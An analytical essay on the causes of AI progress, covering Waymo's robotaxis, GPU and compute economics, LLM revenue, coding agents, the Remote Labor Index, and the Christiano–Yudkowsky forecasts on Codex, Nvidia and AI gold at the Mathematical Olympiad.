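Capability came in stages. Six vehicles drove through a mock city in 2007, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Waymo Attacks Tesla With $16 Billion Bank Account* (2026) dates Waymo's first cars without an attendant, in Phoenix, to 2020. Most of the 13 years in between went into making cars good enough to drive without an attendant. Even in 2026, they still need some human help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops in three months at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car, or about one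 every 200 miles. If the milestone is defined as driving with no human help at all, Waymo has not reached it.

The evidence on safety is stronger for injuries than for deaths. AIPlusInfo's *AI in Autonomous Vehicles* cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re in which Waymo reported 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers over 25 million miles. By the calculation above, that is enough driving to rule out luck, but the comparison is fair only if the human drivers used similar roads. At the rate Waymo was driving in California in the third quarter of 2026, it would take a little over two years to cover 300 million miles and more than 50 years to cover 7 billion.

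### Was regulation the limit?

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about self-driving cars during their argument over sudden progress. Yudkowsky thought that a company with extremely powerful AI could use it to build a true self-driving car, but would then wait years for permission to sell the car. Christiano replied that such cars were "very likely to already be broadly deployed" by then, so the question would be whether their makers could add the improvements. Yudkowsky conceded that ten years would be long enough to get approval in many countries.

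A week later, in a conversation recorded by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he added that a car which copes with 99 per cent of road situations is "economically almost worthless". He blamed this partly on the difficulty of building anything new, because he thought 99 per cent would be good enough in a fenced city with no other cars. Mining companies have run driverless trucks on closed sites since about 2008, so he was right that a simpler environment lowers the standard. But building a new city to save on drivers would be very expensive, and probably few people would have done it even if the law had made it easy.

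The record up to 2020 does not support the claim that regulators were the main obstacle. Arizona required little of companies that tested there, and Uber's car still could not manage half a mile. California had given Cruise its permits and suspended them only after a collision with a pedestrian, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*. In that case the regulator was reacting to a safety failure.

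Regulatory permission has mattered more since then, because Waymo has had a product to expand. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission approved service across 18 counties, including Sacramento and San Diego. Waymo's reported area then grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298. But the company said it would expand gradually, so for now it is permitted to serve a larger area than it does.

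Christiano's prediction looks reasonable but early. Waymo's robotaxi service covered 14 cities in September 2026, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. But Californians drive more than 300 billion miles a year, and at its latest rate Waymo accounts for less than one in 2,000 of them.

### Rides and accidents in late 2026

Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard's analysis of the regulator's figures. That was a record, and 50 per cent more than a year earlier. But rides for the whole quarter fell 3 per cent from the spring, to 4.08 million. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months and resumed only at the end of July.

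Its cars had 201 reported collisions in the quarter, down from 291 in the previous quarter, although they drove 18 per cent further. The rate fell from about 10 per million miles to 6.0. Part of the fall could reflect a change in where the cars were driving. The figure also doesn't show how the cars compare with human drivers, because the regulator counts every contact, however slight, while police records leave out most small bumps.

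Demand may now be one of the limits. Waymo's cars drove nearly 48 per cent of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41 per cent in the spring. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than the number of customers, but the cars could also have been moving into position to serve new areas, or been spread inefficiently while freeway service was returning.

The evidence is thinner outside California. AIPlusInfo reports that the Chinese company Baidu provides over 3.1 million driverless trips a quarter in 20 cities, which would make its service about three-quarters the size of Waymo's in California.

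### Money, learning methods or cheaper sensors?

Increased investment best explains how quickly Waymo's service has spread in 2026. Waymo raised $16 billion in February, when 24/7 Wall St. listed six cities with the service, and by September there were 14. Vidal and Gupta (2026) counted $23.3 billion of private equity investment in autonomous vehicles in the first four months of the year, more than twice the total for 2025. Waymo's cars could already drive without an attendant before that money arrived, so it could have paid for cars and depots but not for the original capability.

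Earlier funding poorly predicts which companies succeeded. Uber, Cruise and Waymo were the three largest spenders in 2020, had access to the same published research and hired from the same pool of engineers. Only Waymo still runs a robotaxi service of its own. It started in 2009, several years before the others, which is consistent with progress depending on accumulated driving experience. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also kept funding Waymo when others stopped funding their projects. Such sustained funding is a form of demand, even if a larger budget over a shorter time would not have achieved the same result.

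Cheaper sensors did more to lower the cost of running a fleet than to bring forward the first driverless rides. Team DAD, a small Californian team, entered the 2005 desert race with a car whose rotating sensor scanned its surroundings with 64 lasers. The car stopped after 26 miles, but most of the vehicles that finished in 2007 carried a version of that sensor, which cost about $75,000. A company losing billions could easily afford that for a test fleet, but hardly for a taxi that had to make a profit.

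The contribution of better learning methods is harder to measure, because no company has published a test like the one in which DeepMind removed AlphaGo's parts one at a time. Tesla's cars offer indirect evidence. They rely on cameras, without laser sensors, and 24/7 Wall St. reported that some were driving unsupervised in Austin by February 2026. Cameras were already cheap and good ten years earlier, when Tesla was promising cars that would drive themselves. The main changes since then were in the neural networks that interpret the images, and in the driving data and computing power used to train them.

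## Language models and coding agents: how sales pay for computing power

Tesla and the companies that develop language models use the same kind of chip, which descends from graphics chips for video games. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Few people paid for one before OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. By August 2026, customers were paying OpenAI and its rival Anthropic at a rate of more than $100 billion a year, and computing power was both companies' largest expense. Computing power can be used for almost any AI task, so customers who buy programming help also pay for progress on tasks that have few buyers.

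### Chips that gamers paid for

A video game must calculate the colour of millions of points on a screen many times a second. Each calculation is simple and hardly depends on the others, so a graphics chip does thousands at once. Neural networks need large amounts of the same kind of arithmetic. In 2007 Nvidia, a leading maker of graphics chips, released CUDA, a set of programming tools that let people use its chips for other purposes.

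Five years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network, on two Nvidia gaming cards that cost about $500 each. Training took five or six days. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Its basic design dated from the 1980s. The 1.2 million training pictures came from ImageNet, an academic project that had paid online workers to label them.

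Suppose ordinary processors would have done a tenth as much of this arithmetic for the same price. Training on them would then have taken about two months. A researcher could have waited that long for a single run, but developing a network takes many failed attempts. If computation per dollar doubled every two years, ordinary processors would have needed another 6.6 years to do the job as cheaply. Gamers' spending had in effect made that computation available 6.6 years sooner. Buyers of AI contributed little. Even in the financial year to January 2016, Nvidia's gaming sales were about eight times its sales to data centres.

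The two markets have since switched roles. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the companies that supply memory for AI chips also supply it for games consoles, phones and cars, and demand from AI drove up prices for all of them in 2025.

### Investors before customers

OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 in 2019 on text from about 8 million web pages. GPT-3 followed in 2020 and was more than 100 times as large, with 175 billion weights. Both used Google's transformer design. In training, the model receives part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the real next token more likely. That token is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data.

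Between the two models, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which had almost no customers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives OpenAI's reported revenue for all of 2022 as $28 million, including the month after it launched ChatGPT. The money for GPT-3 therefore came from people who expected a market or wanted the research done for its own sake.

They also had some idea of what a larger budget would buy. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published a set of scaling laws, which are formulas for how a language model improves as its developers use more data, more weights and more computation. The simplest of them is

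loss = k × C^(−0.05).

C is the compute used in training and k is a constant. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 5 per cent. Suppose a $1 million training run reaches a loss of 3.

| Training budget | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3.00 | 5.0% |
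| $10 million | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| $100 million | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| $1 billion | 2.12 | 12.0% |

Every tenfold increase in the budget cuts the loss by 11 per cent. The first cut costs an extra $9 million, the second $90 million and the third $900 million. The law holds only if the developers enlarge the model and its training text along with the budget, since more computation on the same small body of text soon stops helping.

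The Deep Thought team had made a similar calculation in 1989, when it worked out how many positions a second it would need to search to beat Kasparov, but that team knew which rating it was aiming for. The scaling law predicted a language model's loss, and nobody could say exactly which loss would let a model write a usable computer program. An investor in GPT-3 therefore knew fairly well how much better the model would predict text, but much less about what it would be useful for.

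Better methods could also increase the capability that a given amount of money bought. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that laboratories had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights as its predecessor and was trained on over four times as much text. It took about the same amount of computation to train and performed better.

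A large company could have afforded to train GPT-3 in 2010. Outside estimates put the cost of its training at around $5 million at cloud prices. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, so the same run would have cost roughly $80 million in 2010. But the company would have lacked the transformer, which dates from 2017, and any evidence that a bigger model would be worth the money. Neglect is a better explanation for the delay between 2017 and 2020, because Google had the design, the chips and the cash, yet a small competitor was the first to train a model of that size.

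### Revenue and spending after ChatGPT

Companies in this market usually quote a run rate, which is their recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. You and Bye add up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Date | Combined run rate | Yearly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
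| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |

The total is only approximate because, when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), this difference confused investors in the autumn of 2026. They applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI and estimated a run rate of $70 billion, when the real figure in September was about $50 billion.

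The growth itself is clear, and it changed who pays for the research. Epoch AI cites a December 2025 projection that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation. On those figures, customers covered a little under half of the costs and investors covered the rest. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 2026 and operating expenses of $17.5 billion, which means customers were covering 97 per cent of those expenses.

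Much of the money went into computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million for 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. That spending has grown about fourfold a year. OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts its 2026 commitment at about $50 billion. These sums pay for running models as well as developing them. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* says the two companies together burn through more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training.

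Lenders also pay for computing power, counting on revenue from future customers. In November 2025, when Anthropic's run rate was below $9 billion, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with that plan. The lenders financed the chips on the strength of a five-year lease. They charged 5.75 per cent on most of the money, where the chip company Broadcom agreed to cover losses, and 8.5 per cent on a smaller part without that protection. By the end of September 2026, Nolan reports, Anthropic had committed itself to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute. Anthropic would need 13 years to earn that much at the revenue of its latest quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) points out that annual revenue has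 to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for such commitments to pay off.

### Money meets the chip factories

Chip production responded quickly to ChatGPT at first. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chip companies added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Sales of language models sped up over the same period, while the growth in chips slowed.

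A shortage of money doesn't explain the slowdown. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI capacity in 2026 and still fall short of demand, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* later described the yearly total as approaching $1 trillion. But the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly every advanced AI chip, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three companies make almost all the fast memory these chips use. In December 2025, an executive at one of them, Micron, called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" of a 25-year career.

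When buyers want more chips than factories can produce, part of what they spend goes to higher prices. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. Demand still increases the supply of chips, but only as fast as the slowest company in the supply chain can expand.

### How many years does a tenfold budget save?

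Suppose two laboratories have equally good researchers, but one has ten times as much money for computation. The poorer laboratory reaches the same level later, once cheaper chips, better methods or a bigger budget make up the tenfold difference. How long that takes depends on which of the three are improving.

If chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, chips alone improve about 1.3-fold a year. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that better training methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Anthropic's fourfold annual growth can serve as a proxy for growth in the poorer laboratory's budget.

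| What improves while the poorer laboratory waits | Combined gain per year | Head start from ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.3-fold | 8.3 years |
| Chips and training methods | 3.7-fold | 1 year 9 months |
| Chips, methods and its own budget | 15-fold | 10 months |

The first row resembles computer chess, where a tenfold budget gave a lead of six or seven years. In the conditions of 2026, that lead shrinks to less than a year. Ten times the money still buys a much better model than the competitor's, but the competitor soon catches up because everything else is improving so fast.

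Chinese companies provide a rough check. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Yet according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the Chinese company Z.ai had a freely downloadable model in October 2026 that performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Revenue is a poor measure of a training budget. A follower can also copy methods and learn from the leader's output, which probably makes the lag shorter than the calculation suggests.

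Spending more on an existing model, for example by letting it work longer on each question, can also produce a result earlier. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, paying ten times as much gets the result about 11 months earlier. The rate varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes earlier estimates of about threefold and 24-fold a year for two sets of mathematics problems, and others as high as 1,000-fold.

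Falling prices have not reduced spending. If the price of a given result fell 13-fold in a year when revenue grew 4.7-fold, customers could have bought about 60 times as much AI of the same quality, but many switched to better models instead. Either way, demand at the old price was a poor predictor of demand at the new one, as it had been when ALPAC counted the customers for translation.

### A forecast about Codex

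In their September 2021 argument, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public computer code and had just released. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, which stores much of the world's code, used Codex in Copilot, an assistant that suggests the next few lines as a programmer types.

Yudkowsky thought Codex had appeared "at a surprisingly high base level". Christiano called it a much better demonstration than anything before it, but still not useful, and expected it to improve gradually. In their published exchange, Christiano suggested that its income would rise quickly to a starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky declined to give a forecast. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere were using it within two. If he had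 to bet on a big jump in income, though, he would choose a lightly regulated business like this one.

Doubling Christiano's upper limit of $10 million for 2021 every year gives $80 million for 2024 and $320 million for 2026. The first part of the forecast was fairly accurate. Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot* describes Copilot's path to $100 million a year in two years. IT Brew (2024) reported that by July 2024 Microsoft's chief executive was calling Copilot a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. GitHub's revenue at the time of the purchase was reportedly $200–300 million a year, so Copilot was already at a few times the $80 million forecast for 2024.

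Coding agents came next. Earlier assistants propose code and leave the rest to the programmer. An agent receives a task, reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program, checks the errors and tries again until it marks the work as finished. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, publicly in May 2025. Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) reported a run rate above $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of the year. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) puts the run rate at over $6 billion at the end of March, over $10 billion at the end of April and more than $14 billion in June.

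One product was thus earning at least 44 times what Christiano's curve allowed for the whole technology. At his rate of doubling, that is about five and a half years ahead of the trend. Even if Huxiu's figures were double the true amount, his curve would still have been far too low.

He was less wrong about the shape. Income grew very fast, but it passed through every stage from tens of millions to billions, and customers had been using weaker versions for four years. You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. This fits Yudkowsky's point that a self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of situations may be worth almost nothing. Similarly, a small drop in how often a coding agent makes mistakes may save a programmer much more time, if it means they can leave the agent alone for an hour instead of checking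 every line.

Christiano also claimed more broadly that nobody would get a product worth far more than the industry had spent on research, and this has held up. The whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026, according to an estimate You and Bye quote, while capital spending was several times larger. Christiano had expected investment to reach trillions of dollars, largely in hope of future profit, and the prices of chip-making inputs to rise steeply. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his view of AI development. Spending of nearly $1 trillion a year and a worldwide memory shortage are much closer to what Christiano described, although he had also expected revenue in the trillions by that stage.

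It is unclear how long the growth will last. Anthropic's revenue rose 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 per cent in the third. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. But some of the slowdown reflects competition. OpenAI's new agent, also called Codex, reached 20 million weekly users in August, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes part of OpenAI's recovery to aggressive price cuts. Anthropic's own price reductions and discounts lowered its revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. Yudkowsky warned in 2021 that competing sellers might earn much less than their products were worth, so slower revenue growth need not mean slower technical progress.

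### A forecast about Nvidia

Christiano's second forecast applied his theory of uncrowded fields to chips. He thought Nvidia was selling its GPUs for about ten times what they cost to make. Yudkowsky found it odd that Christiano believed in such a large lead, and asked how Nvidia kept it. Christiano answered that the lead had not been worth much, because historically Nvidia had not sold many GPUs, especially outside gaming. He expected a larger market to attract competitors who would erode the markup over the coming years, and he expected Nvidia to do worse than other companies exposed to AI. The same bet had failed over the previous year, when his chip-company shares rose 50 per cent and Nvidia's rose 70, but he said he liked it even more for the next year.

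Over the next twelve months he was slightly ahead, since Nvidia's shares fell somewhat more than those of TSMC, the company he had proposed for comparison. The bet went badly after ChatGPT's release, and by the end of 2025 Nvidia's shares were worth about eight times their September 2021 price and TSMC's about two and a half times. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from 62 per cent in the financial year to January 2021 to 75 per cent four years later. This means its average selling price rose from 2.7 times production cost to four times. The margin figures cover the whole company, including its gaming cards, so they can't confirm the tenfold markup, but they moved in the opposite direction from the forecast.

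Nvidia has competitors. Google designs its own TPUs, and Anthropic's lease covers more than a gigawatt of them. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped twice as much computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. But Nvidia still accounted for over 66 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Christiano admitted during the conversation that he had expected Google to compete harder for this market.

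His reasoning left out the time it takes to build factories. A rival can design a good chip in a few years, but it must then join the same queue at TSMC and buy memory from the same three companies. As long as every supplier sells all it can make, none has much reason to cut prices. Nvidia also benefited from software, because researchers had been writing programs for CUDA since before AlexNet.

Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and its successor cost $34,000 in 2022, but Epoch AI calculates that the later chip did 17 times as much computation per dollar. The long-run trend would have given a factor of about five. Part of the gain came from using less precise numbers in the calculations, and chip designers have now made most of the gains available from that method.

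### Why programming came early

Programming has four advantages over most office work as a use for AI: customers pay for it, computers can check the results, models can learn from a great deal of public code, and the laboratories need it themselves.

Sales cannot be the original cause of language models' coding ability. GPT-3 could already write small pieces of code, though OpenAI had not designed it to, because the web pages in its training data contained some. OpenAI then trained Codex on 159 gigabytes of code from GitHub, and in 2021 tested it on 164 short programming problems. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of them at the first attempt, while the GPT-3 model it was compared with solved none. The improvement came from free text, before there was much of a market for coding models.

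The same experiment showed the value of automatic checking. When OpenAI's researchers let Codex write 100 answers to each problem, at least one passed the tests for 70.2 per cent of the problems. A computer with good tests can find a correct answer among the 100 at almost no cost, whereas without tests somebody has to read them all.

Developers later used the same checks for reinforcement learning, as DeepMind had done with the results of Go games. The model learns from whether its programs pass the tests, so developers can improve its programming directly by using more compute, provided the tests are good. A program can pass the tests and still be slow, insecure or hard for others to understand.

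Language models quickly got better at repairing real software. In October 2023 researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago collected 2,294 problems that users had reported in public software projects, each with tests to check a repair. The best model fixed 2 per cent. In November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 fixed about 81 per cent of a subset of 500, which was easier because OpenAI had left out unclear and unfair problems when selecting it.

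Once the products worked, sales probably sped up progress. The Decoder credits coding tools with most of Anthropic's rise past OpenAI in revenue, and that revenue pays for compute. But sales are a poor explanation for why programming came before other jobs. In official statistics for 2023, computer and mathematical occupations accounted for about 6 per cent of American wages, and managers earned more than twice as much in total. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang et al., 2026) matched over 72,000 tasks from 43 tests of AI agents to American occupations and found that the tests concentrated on programming, while most employment and pay were elsewhere. These tests don't measure spending on agents, but developers who cared only about total wages would have spread their attention differently.

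The laboratories' own needs are part of the reason. A company that trains models employs many programmers, knows what they want and can have them test a new agent the same day. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. An agent that speeds up AI research may be worth building even if nobody outside the company buys it. This is demand under the definition used here, but it would not appear in sales figures.

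### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance work outside programming lets us separate some of these causes. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) collects 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, half of which had taken more than 11.5 hours. The projects include video, animation, product design, architecture, audio and data analysis, and involve less programming than most tests of agents. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would find its result at least as good as the freelancer's.

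In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects, or about six of them. A month later Claude Opus 4.5 was fixing four-fifths of the selected software problems. The leading coding models of that autumn were among those that did badly on the freelance projects, so general computing power had not improved performance equally on every kind of task. Some of the difference is explained by the length of the software problems, most of which would take a skilled person under an hour.

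In 2025, agents did best at editing audio, making simple images such as logos and advertisements, writing reports and producing interactive charts. They did badly at projects whose parts had to be consistent. In a set of views of one building, for example, the house looked different from one picture to the next. Some agents delivered a video a few seconds long when the client had asked for several minutes, or files that would not open. An agent can't easily notice such mistakes if it has no reliable way of looking at its own work, whereas in software it can learn from a failed test that something is wrong and often where.

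By November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, or about 99 of the 240 projects. With a sample of this size, the true figure for similar work could easily be six points higher or lower, but that margin is small compared with a 16-fold rise in 13 months. Two other strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent in the same comparison.

Most of this work has no automatic test, and a laboratory does not need architectural drawings for its own research, so the rise cannot come mainly from the special advantages of programming. Most likely, general models improved, paid for largely by buyers of coding agents, and this made them better at freelance work too. Programming skill itself may explain some of the improvement, because an agent can make a chart, an animation or a three-dimensional model by writing a script that draws it. Developers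 may also have worked directly on these kinds of tasks after the index drew attention to them.

The index doesn't show how much of programming's lead came from automatic checks, how much from public code and how much from the laboratories' interest in it, since freelance design has no automatic checks and attracts little interest from the laboratories. Mathematics is more useful for separating these causes, because a computer can check a formal proof but few customers will pay for one. An agent that succeeds at well-described projects may still be unable to replace an employee. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of its staff.

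## Mathematics: fast progress with few paying customers

Few people will pay for a mathematical proof. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Each prize would cover five researcher-years at the rate assumed earlier. Self-driving cars promised far larger sales and still arrived years late. AI progress in mathematics was fast. In 2021 the best language models tested on the MATH dataset solved about 7% of its problems, which were drawn from high school competitions. In 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

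### The Olympiad challenge

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. It has six problems worth seven points each, and students get four and a half hours for each set of three. About 8 per cent of contestants win gold, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) of Google DeepMind.

In 2019 Leonardo de Moura, the creator of the proof-checking language Lean, and several colleagues proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI system that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system would receive each problem in Lean and have to return a proof that Lean could check. It would have the same time limit as the students, no limit on computing power, and no partial credit. Its developers would have to publish it before the contest.

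The challenge had no prize money. When somebody asked about a reward in the discussion *IMO Grand Challenge*, de Moura (2019) jokingly listed "glory, awards, AI legend status, 7 digit salaries". In the same discussion, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalled laughing when he first heard the idea. A year later, de Moura told Quanta Magazine (2020) that Lean would probably score zero. His colleague Daniel Selsam thought mathematics was much harder than Go because a mathematician must first find the best game, not just the best move.

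A separate competition, the AIMO Prize, later offered $5 million for gold-level performance. That would pay 25 researchers for a year, but OpenAI's computing commitment for 2026 averages more than $5 million an hour.

### The bet

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky chose the International Mathematical Olympiad as a forecast on which they clearly disagreed. Christiano at first thought an AI gold medal was well over five years away. After looking through ten years of problems, he noticed that four correct answers out of six were sometimes enough for gold, and decided it was more likely than he had thought. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he gave an 8 per cent chance of gold by the 2025 contest, against Yudkowsky's 16 per cent or more. He gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI system would solve the hardest problem at any contest through 2025.

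They bet credibility instead of money. The winner's credit depended on how much more probability he had given to the actual outcome, measured in bits:

if an AI system wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(16/8) = 1 bit

if none does, Christiano gains log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits

One bit means that someone who trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky's forecasts twice as much weight as Christiano's. Christiano later agreed that this adjustment was too large, since neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

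Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected more effort to help. Christiano pointed out that so little money had gone into automatic theorem proving that spending could easily rise by several orders of magnitude, but he did not expect even that to be enough for gold. He thought DeepMind or OpenAI would have a reasonable chance of a bronze if they tried seriously, and that the publicity might then lead to a larger effort. Yudkowsky suspected that the field needed a new method, just as progress in Go had depended on combining neural networks with tree search. The forecasting site Metaculus gave about an 8 per cent chance that a system would meet the Grand Challenge by 2025, and a median date of 2039.

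### Silver, gold and full marks

| Contest | System | Score out of 42 | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | Silver |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | Gold |
| 2025 | Experimental reasoning model (OpenAI) | 35 | Gold |
| 2026 | Separate systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu | 42 | Gold, with full marks |

The 2024 score was one point short of gold, and only around 60 students did better, as Scientific American reported. Google DeepMind (2024) used two specialised systems, which solved four of the six problems. People first translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them.

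A year later the developers no longer needed the translation or the extra time. According to The Decoder, Gemini read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and official IMO judges reviewed them. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the company's model worked under the students' rules, without tools or the internet. Harmonic's Aristotle system also reached gold that summer, with formal proofs, according to a timeline published by Lean.

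Users of Lean's discussion forum, including Thaman (2025) in *gdm claims gold medal*, pointed out that Google's result did not meet the terms of the Grand Challenge because the model was proprietary and did not use Lean. Christiano's terms for the bet were looser on both points, so Yudkowsky won.

Christiano's 4 per cent forecast narrowly held up. Neither of the 2025 models in the table solved the sixth problem, usually the hardest. In 2024 AlphaProof solved the sixth problem, which only five students managed, but under Christiano's rule the hardest that year was the third, on combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). The two Chinese companies announced full marks in July 2026, after the bet had ended. Only seven of that year's 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

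### Did the forecasters misjudge the effort or the difficulty?

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained his error in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He called his first, very low estimates a classic case of overrating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, but he had corrected them within a week. He thought the main reason for his error was that public progress had been close to the 90th percentile of what he expected.

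Misjudging the difficulty seems to have been his larger mistake, since he had already considered what a huge increase in spending might do. He had imagined a fairly conventional theorem prover that could handle geometry, inequalities and some kinds of equation, and estimated that those skills would be enough for gold in 10 to 20 per cent of years. The 2024 result closely matched this picture. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems.

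He and Metaculus also had no easy way to measure the relevant effort. Language models had improved mainly because investors, and later customers, paid for models that could do many other things, so an analyst who added up the spending on theorem proving would have missed most of that effort. Yudkowsky's suspicion that a new method was missing was closer to what happened, but he had given odds of only about one in six, and one success at those odds is weak evidence for his general view of progress.

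### How a proof checker trains a model

Lean checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. Suppose we want to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, the statement looks like this:

```
theorem sum_even (a b k m : ℤ)
    (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n : ℤ, a + b = 2 * n
```

The first two lines introduce four whole numbers, a, b, k and m, and the assumptions that a is twice k and b is twice m. The last line is the statement to prove, that a + b is twice some whole number n. A proof has to specify n and show that a + b is twice n.

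A careless student might reason that even numbers have the form 2k, so two of them add up to 4k, which is twice 2k. A model that made the same mistake would submit

```
⟨2 * k, by omega⟩
```

where "omega" is Lean's routine for this kind of arithmetic. Lean rejects the attempt, because b is 2m, and m need not equal k. For example, if a is 2 and b is 4, then k is 1 and the sum is 6, not 4. A correct attempt names k + m instead:

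```
⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

Lean accepts this proof, because 2k + 2m equals 2(k + m).

The checker's result can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, much like a win or a loss in Go. AlphaProof proposes proof steps and searches through possible continuations. When it completes a proof that Lean accepts, training makes those steps more likely in future. DeepMind trained it this way on millions of problems. According to Nature Asia, this gives it an advantage over models that learn from ordinary text, whose reasoning is difficult to verify.

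Automatic checking also makes a very large search worthwhile, as it did for Codex. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of proving a statement on each attempt, 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include a correct proof, but a mathematician would need five working years to check them all at an hour each.

Neither training nor search works if the chance of success is practically zero, because the model then never earns a reward. AlphaProof's developers dealt with this partly by generating variations of each contest problem. The system trained on those until it could solve the original.

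Tests check programs automatically in a similar way, but they cover only some cases, whereas a formal proof covers all of them. The remaining risk is that somebody has written the wrong statement. If a translator accidentally added the assumption that a equals b, Lean would accept the careless student's proof, and the theorem would be true but much less useful.

One large disadvantage of formal mathematics compared with programming was that people had written little of it. A model can partly make up for this by generating its own proofs and learning from the correct ones, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games.

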